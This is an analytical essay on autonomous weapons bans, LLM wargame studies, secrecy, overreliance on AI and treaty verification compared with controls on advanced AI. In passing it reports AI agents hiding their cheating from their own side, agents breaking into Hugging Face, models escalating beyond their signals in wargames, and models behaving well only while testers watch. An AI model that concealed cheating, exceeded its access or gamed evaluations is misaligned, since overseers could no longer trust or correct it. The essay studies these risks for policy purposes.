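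The models also deceived each other. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but in nuclear exchanges it often went further than it had signaled. This is not necessarily evidence of misalignment, because the game allowed bluffing and a human player who bluffed would simply be playing well. The models were deceiving an opponent on behalf of their own side, whereas the OpenAI agents deceived their own side when they tried to hide their cheating.

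Researchers can use games like these to see how a model's advice changes with deadlines, wording or an opponent's behaviour, and can easily repeat them. But the games can't measure how often a real government would follow the advice. A president can consult generals and allies, and knows that real people will die. A model may treat a fictional crisis as a story that calls for drama. Payne's scenarios encouraged boldness, for instance with a warning to a rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and he had no human players for comparison. He writes that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions.

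The experiments provide little evidence about AI escaping control, because the models pursued victory as instructed. The experiments do provide evidence of a more ordinary danger, that a government follows bad advice from a system that works as designed.

### Secrecy

Outsiders know a good deal about the OpenAI incident because both companies published accounts of it and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, investigated independently. The UN panel then combined these sources. If the same thing happened in a classified military laboratory, there might be no published accounts or independent investigation. The panel's mandate also covers only non-military uses of AI.

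The panel also notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every new pattern. Suppose a failure occurs in one deployment out of 200, and ten organisations each have 100 deployments. Each organisation has a 39 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once, but only a 9 per cent chance of seeing it more than once. Most that see it will see it only once and may dismiss it as a fluke. If all ten pooled their records, they would expect to find about five cases.

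Military use can also hide a model's failures from the company that made it. Anthropic, for example, could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Any supplier whose model runs on a classified network has the same problem.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also expect that as civilian AI becomes more useful in war, governments will restrict researchers' publications and foreign travel and draw university laboratories into classified work. Some of them had already made this argument in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024). Most of these restrictions are still only predicted, though governments already control exports of AI chips. Such restrictions would seriously harm AI safety, because outside researchers find many of the faults in AI models and need access to the models to do so.

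Secrecy has benefits too. A classified network with no connection to the internet is a better place to test a dangerous agent than the one OpenAI used, and strict security makes a model harder to steal. Armed forces also investigate their own accidents, but an internal warning helps only if somebody acts on it, as the Patriot shootdowns showed.

Commercial laboratories also keep secrets, and they have fewer inspectors than an army does. Classification adds legal penalties for revealing secrets. Of the four claims, the one about secrecy has the best support, because it rests on existing rules and doesn't require predicting the goals of future AI. Secrecy is also easier to fix than the other problems. A government could report failures to other laboratories without revealing which weapon was involved or where.

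### Habit

The *Singapore Consensus* distinguishes between AI actively undermining human control and people passively giving it up. The habit claim is about people giving up control. According to this claim, a society that lets a machine decide whether a person dies will find it hard to insist that humans make decisions about loans, prison sentences or the running of a power grid.

Plenty of evidence shows that people rely too much on machines within a single task. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when this took extra effort, or when they already viewed AI favourably. In a clinical study, doctors who had used AI for several months became about 6 per cent worse at finding tumours without it.

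Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite an experiment that more closely resembles a decision to kill. Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) briefly showed people images of enemies and civilians and asked them to decide which targets to attack in a simulated drone mission. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, people usually changed their minds, and their decisions became less accurate. The participants were not trained soldiers and nobody was in danger, but the researchers had tried to make them take the consequences seriously.

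These findings support Simmons-Edler and colleagues' proposal to ban "AI generals", systems that give orders to human soldiers. An officer who defers to a fluent machine may stop questioning it, and the officer's subordinates may then find it harder to object. But this is overreliance on one system in one job. The habit claim needs evidence that accepting autonomous weapons makes people less careful about other AI, and none of these experiments tested that.

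Civilian use of AI could just as well influence military use. Hundreds of millions of people used chatbots at work before most armies had an autonomous drone, and soldiers bring their civilian habits with them. Older weapons also offer little evidence that relying on machines in war leads to relying on them elsewhere. Armies have used mines for well over a century without becoming noticeably more willing to let machines run courts or hospitals. Concern about killer robots may even have made governments more attentive to human control, since it led to years of debate about what "human control" means.

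### What a weapons ban would leave alone

Even if all four claims were true, a ban on autonomous weapons would address only part of the danger. The UN expert group's definition of these weapons doesn't cover language models that plan campaigns, interpret a rival's intentions, or recommend targets to an officer who really makes the decision. It also excludes most cyber operations, because they kill nobody directly.

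A narrower ban on learning in the field would do even less to prevent loss of control. A model can acquire a misaligned goal in training, and freezing its settings afterwards keeps the goal in place. A frozen model can also write notes for itself, use other programs and change its plans in response to what it finds. The hash check used to prove that a drone's model has not learned would detect none of this, because the settings would be unchanged.

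Simmons-Edler and colleagues make some of the best arguments about haste and secrecy, but they don't propose a general ban. In a conference presentation, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues called autonomous weapons "too useful to get ban buy-in" and preferred limits on their use, development and autonomy. They also propose bans on AI generals and on AI control of nuclear launches, which would cover systems that a ban on autonomous drones would miss.

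A weapons ban could still reduce the danger slightly. It would give armies one less reason to connect a general-purpose model directly to a weapon, and might slow one part of the competition between states. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were training for cybersecurity work. Armies want that skill too, and every version of the ban discussed in Geneva would let them keep developing it.

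## How the two concerns are connected in arms-control debate

People who argue about autonomous weapons often bring in advanced AI, and vice versa, though banning the weapons would hardly slow work on advanced AI. Some hope that governments afraid of losing control of their own machines will keep to a ban even if nobody could catch them breaking it. Pakistan has argued that the qualities that let a commander control a weapon also let investigators find out what it did. Sceptics think a ban that nobody can check would make rivals more suspicious and speed up the race between them. Campaigners for treaties on advanced AI point to weapons treaties as precedents.

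### When cheating is dangerous to the cheat

The condition for compliance used so far, *g* < *p* × *c*, counts only what other governments might do to a cheat. A forbidden system might also harm the state that builds it. Write *q* for the extra chance that cheating leads to a loss of control, and *L* for what the state would then lose. It complies when

$$g < p \times c + q \times L$$

Suppose a state would gain 10 by cheating, the chance of detection is 30 per cent and the penalty is 20. The expected penalty is 6, which is less than the gain, so the state cheats. If its advisers also see a 5 per cent risk of a loss worth 100, the total expected loss rises to 11 and the state complies. If they put that risk at 1 per cent, the total is 7 and the state cheats. At 4 per cent, the total expected loss equals the gain.

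The extra term works without inspectors, because hiding a programme from foreigners doesn't make it any safer. But the result depends on an estimate nobody can check. No known method could distinguish a 3 per cent risk from a 5 per cent one in a system that doesn't exist yet, so officials who want to go ahead can look for an adviser who gives the lower figure.

Fear of losing control deters cheating most effectively when a government thinks disaster is still avoidable, because only the risk that a state adds by cheating counts. If the state thinks its rivals' systems already carry a 50 per cent chance of the same disaster, its own 5 per cent raises the total only from 50 to 52.5 per cent. The extra term then shrinks from 5 to 2.5, the right-hand side falls to 8.5, and the state cheats.

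Whether fear of losing control gives states a reason to comply with a ban also depends on which loss they fear. A drone that changes its own targets might attack friendly troops or start a border clash, and a general can weigh that risk against the drone's military value. A permanent loss of control over advanced AI would be far worse, but a program that recognises tanks adds almost nothing to the chance of it. Fear of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is therefore a reason to comply with a treaty on advanced AI. The fear relevant to a ban on learning weapons is of accidents like those involving the Patriot missile system.

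It is hard to tell whether the great powers share either fear. In July 2026 China's president, Xi Jinping, called for measures to "forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American research group that warns of human extinction. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, describes the major powers as beginning to agree on the most catastrophic dangers.

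In September, after researchers at Anthropic warned of human extinction, China dismissed what it saw as "fearmongering", according to *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times by Catherine Thorbecke. She thinks Beijing worries more about people using AI to tear society apart. But *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a news report in the same paper, found that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks. A government can plan for a danger in private and still play it down when a rival's companies announce it.

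The American commentator Noah Smith (2026) writes in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that China needs to be "properly scared". He wants Beijing to raise its estimate of the risk, which means a larger *q* in the inequality. But a warning from a competitor looks like a trick to slow you down. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, a comment for the London institute Chatham House, takes Anthropic's warning seriously but objects to using it as cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. If American officials did use it that way, Chinese officials would have good reason to discount it.

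A harder objection is that states readily ban only what they never wanted. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* cites Biden and Xi's joint statement in Lima in late 2024, on keeping human control over nuclear weapons, as proof that limited agreements are possible. It is, but neither government was known to want a machine to control its nuclear weapons. When *g* is close to zero, almost any fear is enough to bring agreement. China's five traits have the same weakness, since no army wants a weapon that attacks indiscriminately and that it can't switch off.

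Atmospheric nuclear testing is a better test case, because states wanted to do it. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop, partly because they feared the radioactive fallout that was reaching their own people. But they were able to move their tests underground, and France and China kept testing in the atmosphere for years. So a shared danger can help persuade states to comply with a ban if they also have a tolerable substitute. For weapons that learn in the field, the substitute is retraining at the base. Armies that want autonomous targeting because of jamming have only partial substitutes, so fear would have to play a larger part in getting them to comply.

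### Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable

At the UN expert group's last session, which opened on 31 August 2026, delegates argued for days over four words in the chair's draft, which asked states to ensure that autonomous weapons were predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Roughly, a weapon is predictable if people can anticipate what it will do, reliable if it does that consistently, traceable if investigators can reconstruct what it did, and explainable if they can find out why it did it.

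According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan's delegate gave the fullest defence of the four properties, which he called the "load-bearing connection" between human control and accountability. Another paragraph required people to judge from a weapon's anticipated effects whether an attack would be lawful. He argued that they can't do that unless they can anticipate the weapon's behaviour, and that their judgement means little if it behaves differently next time. Later paragraphs required states to hold individuals accountable and to investigate violations, which is impossible after the event if nobody can trace or explain what the weapon did.

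The same reasoning applies to verification. An army's lawyers can use a log to see who approved a new target, and a treaty body could do the same if the army handed the log over. Testers can also learn more from a few trials when a weapon is predictable, because its behaviour in trials is a better guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

A weapon can have some of these properties without the others, though. A simple landmine is very predictable, since it explodes when somebody steps on it, but it keeps no record of who laid it or when. A learning drone could log every change to its model and still act in ways its commander didn't expect. The four properties would have made outside verification easier, but the draft left investigations to each state's internal mechanisms, so the records would have stayed with the army that had the most to hide.

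The delegations that wanted changes did not all object to the same words:

| State | Predictable | Reliable | Traceable | Explainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| France | Soften | Keep | Soften | Soften |
| India | Soften | Soften | Reservations | Reservations |
| Israel | Soften | Soften | Delete | Delete |
| China | Delete | No objection | Delete | Delete |
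| United States | Leave out | Test for it | Leave out | Leave out |
| Russia | Define first | No objection | Define first | Define first |

Reliability was the least controversial, presumably because every army wants weapons that work. Traceability and explainability had the fewest supporters among the objectors, and an investigator needs those two most. Of the reasons given, China's was the closest to an objection to outside scrutiny. Its delegate wanted to respect each country's jurisdiction and military circumstances and avoid interfering in domestic affairs.

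Russia complained that nobody had defined the terms or said how armies would apply them. Its delegate offered to work on definitions but would not accept the terms without them. The United Arab Emirates, which wanted predictability and reliability in the text, agreed that the other terms had no common technical or legal definition. The objection is fair for explainability, a word engineers use in several senses, but less convincing for traceability, since armies already keep logs of remotely controlled attacks. India also had reservations about "traceable", yet in the same speech its delegate asked for "proper tracing and record keeping" throughout a weapon's life, to keep it away from terrorists. He meant tracing the weapon's whereabouts, not its decisions. Still, a state that records where a weapon goes for its own security has a weaker case against recording what the weapon decides.

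The chair had removed the word "adequately" to make the text less ambiguous, which gave several delegations a new reason to oppose it. Türkiye's objection was the most directly about machine learning. Its delegate said, "Absolute predictability is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems," and asked for the word to be restored. France made a similar request because total explainability may be neither possible nor necessary in weapons that use machine learning.

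"Adequately" can be given a measurable meaning. If states agreed that a weapon must make fewer than one wrong attack in a thousand, testers could be 95 per cent confident of this after about 3,000 trials without an error, provided the trials resembled the conditions of use. They would do this once for a frozen model, but for a weapon that learned in the field, they would strictly need another 3,000 trials after every change that affected its targeting. Armies could meet such a standard, but not with a weapon that updated itself every hour.

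The American delegate rejected the paragraph's underlying idea that states should have to understand their weapons as such. "No such norm exists under IHL," the delegate said, according to the automatic transcript, and the United States would accept testing only to serve the existing rules on attacks. Ireland's delegate answered that international humanitarian law is "a floor, not a ceiling", and pointed to the CCW's protocol on mines, which contains engineering requirements absent from the general law, such as self-destruct deadlines for some mines. The ICRC, in its working paper, also thought that the properties belonged within humanitarian law, because together with the rule on anticipated effects they put the ban on indiscriminate weapons into practice.

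The group eventually dropped all four, including reliability. It also removed references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states whose demands weakened the text. The final report still requires commanders to exercise judgement, but it no longer specifies the properties a weapon must have for anyone to be able to judge it.

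Russia's delegate asked to restore a sentence from the group's 2019 report that explicitly lists "risk of loss of control of the system" alongside unintended engagements, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists. States would consider these risks "as appropriate" when designing, testing and deploying weapons. The phrase refers to a weapon its operators can't stop, not to advanced AI. Russia's request also shows that the phrase commits a government to little when it isn't tied to a measurable property.

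### A ban that nobody can check

An army that can't find out whether its enemy is cheating has to guess, and a cautious army will guess the worst. In the earlier example, a state gained 10 by cheating on a rival that complied, but 18 if the rival was already cheating. Let *b* be the probability that the state assigns to its rival's cheating. Its expected gain is then 10 + 8*b*. Even with the 5 per cent risk of losing control, the total cost of cheating is only 11, so it complies only if

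$$10 + 8b < 11, \quad \text{that is,} \quad b < 0.125$$

A one-in-eight chance that its rival is cheating is enough to make one side cheat too. The rival makes the same calculation, and if either side learns of the other's precautions, its suspicion rises further. Both may end up building a weapon that neither would have built if it had trusted the other.

Something similar happened with biological weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the secret Soviet programme who later defected, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the United States was also cheating on the 1972 convention. By his own account, he changed his mind in December 1991, nearly two decades into the Soviet programme, when he toured former American weapons sites and found no sign of an American one.

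It's harder to show that a ban makes matters worse than no ban. Without a ban, rivals race openly. A ban intensifies the race only if secrecy leads each side to imagine a bigger enemy programme than it would otherwise have seen. That is unlikely between Russia and Ukraine, which collect each other's wreckage every day. It's more likely between countries at peace, such as the United States and China, whose officers have to infer what the other side's drones can do from exercises and advertising.

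The risk of a ban also depends on how much a state gains by breaking it. If only detection mattered, a ban on learning in the field would be the riskiest, because a software change leaves no outward mark. But suppose in-field learning is worth only 2 to an army that can retrain its weapons overnight, and 4 if the enemy is already using it. The expected penalty of 6 is then enough by itself to deter a state, even one certain that its rival is cheating. The race argument is much stronger against an unverifiable ban on autonomous targeting, where the gain is large.

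Supporters of a ban reply that imperfect checks still help, and the arithmetic supports this. If inspections raised the chance of detection from 30 to 45 per cent, they would still miss more than half of cheats. But the expected penalty would rise to 9 and the total expected loss from cheating to 14, so the state would comply until its suspicion reached 50 per cent instead of 12.5 per cent.

Inspections that find nothing also reduce the suspicion itself. Suppose a state thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival is cheating, and inspectors who would catch a cheat 45 per cent of the time come back with nothing. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the suspicion becomes

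$$\frac{0.40 \times 0.55}{0.40 \times 0.55 + 0.60} \approx 0.27$$

A second clean visit would bring it down to about 17 per cent if the two visits were independent, though they wouldn't be if the rival had one good hiding place. False alarms raise it, so an inspector who misread a memory chip and reported a breach could cancel the effect of several years of clean visits.

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as announcing exercises in advance or inviting observers, meant to reduce suspicion by making an army's intentions easier to read. Several delegations in Geneva supported a voluntary exchange of practices on legal reviews, as long as it protected their secrets. States could also deposit hashes of their targeting models with a third party before an exercise, which could confirm afterwards that the models hadn't changed. But a state with something to hide could deposit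 the hash of a harmless model, so this would reassure only those already inclined to trust that state.

Chinese official writing favours starting with issues much further from the battlefield. 青原 (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, attributes the lack of progress on controlling military AI to falling trust between the great powers, and blames that distrust on American-style export controls and exclusive clubs. The essay proposes cooperating first on less sensitive matters such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Such projects might make officials more willing to talk. But sharing flood forecasts with a rival would teach an air force nothing about the rival's drones, so the effect on *b* would probably be small.

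Experts who met in London in December 2025 were less hopeful about the military case. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) summarises their closed discussion, which included 76 people from governments, companies, universities and campaigns. Some thought that rivalry would push states to put speed before restraint, because they would fear falling behind if they limited themselves. They also expected it to be hard to prove that a person was doing more than "rubber-stamping" a machine's proposals. Two armies could therefore still suspect each other even if both had people approving every attack.

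### Finding a training run and finding a drone

Campaigners for limits on advanced AI often cite older treaties. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal launched in September 2025, urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. By early December they had not done so. Its press release names international agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents. However, the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and its largest known violator helped to write it, so it is an awkward precedent for campaigners who insist on verification.

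A treaty on autonomous weapons would be a closer precedent in subject, but it would need surprisingly different methods because inspectors would be looking for different things.

The usual proposal for advanced AI is to watch computing power. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A modern AI chip can do something like 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so a training run of that size would keep 10,000 chips busy for

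$$\frac{10^{25}}{10^{15} \times 10^{4}} = 10^{6} \text{ seconds}$$

or about 12 days. Ten thousand chips need a large building, cooling and around ten megawatts of electricity. Satellites, power companies and chip makers' sales records could all help to reveal them.

Training a recognition model with five million settings on a million or so images might take about 10¹⁸ operations, ten million times fewer. One such chip could do it in 17 minutes, and a good gaming computer could do it overnight. Learning in the field takes even less computing power. The research drones mentioned earlier learned on board with 19 milliwatts, roughly a five-hundred-millionth of the power those 10,000 chips draw. A system that monitors computing power could not detect learning on this scale without also reporting every student project and mobile phone.

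Records of attacks have the opposite weakness, because they cannot detect the training of a dangerous model. Altmann's sealed recordings show what happened around the time a weapon fired. A company that spends three months training such a model produces no attack to record, and by the time the model did any harm, the treaty would already have failed. A state could keep perfect attack records for its drones while training any model it liked in a data centre.

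Some tools would serve both treaties. A hash works on a file of any size, so it could show that a laboratory had not altered a large model since its evaluators tested it, just as it could for a drone's model. The experts in London wanted developers of advanced AI to make tamper-proof commitments of this kind before release. The secure chips that Aarne and Petrie examined would suit data centres better than drones. Nitze's standard, that a significant breach would be noticed in time, also applies to both treaties.

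One rule discussed in London would cover both subjects. The Future Society lists, under loss of control rather than weapons, an outright ban on "online learning" and on systems that update their own settings in real time, to stop AI from improving faster than people can follow. Taken literally, the ban would forbid the gun that corrects its aim after each miss, and it would be stricter on learning weapons than anything now under discussion in Geneva. Arms-control inspectors and the London experts want it for different reasons. The inspectors worry that a weapon will no longer match the version that lawyers approved, whereas the experts worried about runaway growth in ability, which a recognition model on a battery-powered drone can't achieve.

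The subject can also be divided into *uses* of AI and *behaviours* of AI systems. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on a policy site run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counts lethal autonomous weapons among the uses that should be forbidden. Copying itself without permission is a behaviour that a system should be unable to show, whatever anyone tells it to do. Authorities enforce a ban on a use by watching the user, but for a forbidden behaviour the article would make the developer prove in advance that the system will not cross the line, as the operator of a nuclear plant has to prove that an accident is very unlikely. Developers of today's language models probably cannot do this, according to the article, because nobody understands the models well enough. An army would face the same difficulty if it had to prove that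 a learning weapon could never change its targets. The software limits described earlier, such as a clock or a counter, would help the army more than they would help a company whose model writes its own programs.

The more ambitious treaty, on advanced AI, may in one respect be easier to verify. Few organisations can train the largest models, and their buildings are hard to hide, whereas a workshop can build a crude autonomous weapon. This weakens the idea that states should practise on drones before they move on to advanced AI. The advantage may not last, because, as the London experts pointed out, more efficient methods reduce the computing power a given ability requires. If that requirement fell by two-thirds a year, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need about 4 × 10²³ in three years and fall below the threshold. The experts also expected governments to claim exemptions for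 national security. They noted that a clever model might behave well while testers were watching, so inspectors who had found the building would still not know what the model would do.

A precedent can also discourage later efforts. After the expert group had worked for three years, the November review conference could agree only to "elaborate" an instrument of uncertain status. Diplomats who saw this may conclude that a treaty on advanced AI needs a different forum or has no chance.

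### Who joins the two subjects and who separates them

The 2025 appeal connects the two concerns most plainly. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates, and its creators gave autonomous weapons and AI command of nuclear arsenals as examples of uses to ban, SpaceDaily reported. The text warns that "meaningful human control", a phrase campaigners against killer robots had used for years, will become harder to keep. Its organisers chose not to build the text around human extinction because that would have put off most of the heads of state they hoped would sign. "Human control" was easier to support, partly because the phrase covers both an officer's ability to call off a drone and humanity's ability to switch off its computers.

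Max Tegmark, whose institute campaigns on both subjects, responded to the November conference by blaming the consensus rule for an "empty agreement" that would drag the talks out for years, according to Løvold. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said the delay put "civilians and humanity at risk". Weapons already on the battlefield justify both comments, even if AI never escapes human control altogether.

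The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC come close to connecting the two concerns in their joint appeal of August 2026. Guterres and Spoljaric write that autonomous weapons reduce human control over the use of force, that a race towards greater autonomy is under way, and that states should act before the weapons have "proliferated beyond control", by which they mean that too many armies and armed groups would have them. The appeal cites the alarm of scientists and engineers who develop these systems, but it doesn't mention advanced AI escaping human control. It bases its case on civilians, accountability and what the two leaders call a moral red line, the autonomous targeting of people by machines.

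In the *Qiushi* essay, 青原 warns that armies are deploying uncrewed combat systems faster, that automated command leaves less time to decide, and that an algorithm's misjudgement could quickly escalate a conflict. 青原 finds it "even more alarming" that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human restraint, and might develop unexpected goals and threaten human survival. The essay treats these dangers as two examples of risks that cross borders, and does not argue that one causes the other. It recommends long-term dialogue on autonomous weapons, a much weaker measure than a ban. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a blogger's survey of Chinese reactions, adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

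Those who keep the subjects apart have several reasons. The CCW deals with conventional weapons, and in September the American delegation repeatedly asked for each paragraph to connect to humanitarian law and the group's mandate. A speech about superintelligence would have strengthened that complaint. The Philippines' delegate described the room as split between states that thought existing humanitarian law sufficient and states that wanted further guardrails, and both sides were arguing about commanders, civilians and targets. Evidence is another reason. Investigators can examine a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, whereas a government that finds talk of extinction fanciful, as some Chinese officials said they did in September, could use it to dismiss the whole subject.

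Most of the experts' work in London followed the same division, with autonomous weapons and loss of control under separate headings. Several experts wanted to treat red lines for weapons as interpretations of existing humanitarian law and pursue them in the UN talks already under way. Others doubted that those talks could produce anything, because many of the governments involved might dilute the result. For advanced AI, participants broadly preferred gradual steps through coalitions of willing states, purchasing rules and national laws.

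Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the leaders of the two leading AI powers, discussed both subjects when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Trump said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting gives little detail, and neither government has published a verifiable rule. In Geneva that same week, the United States and Russia were cutting back a proposal to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons.
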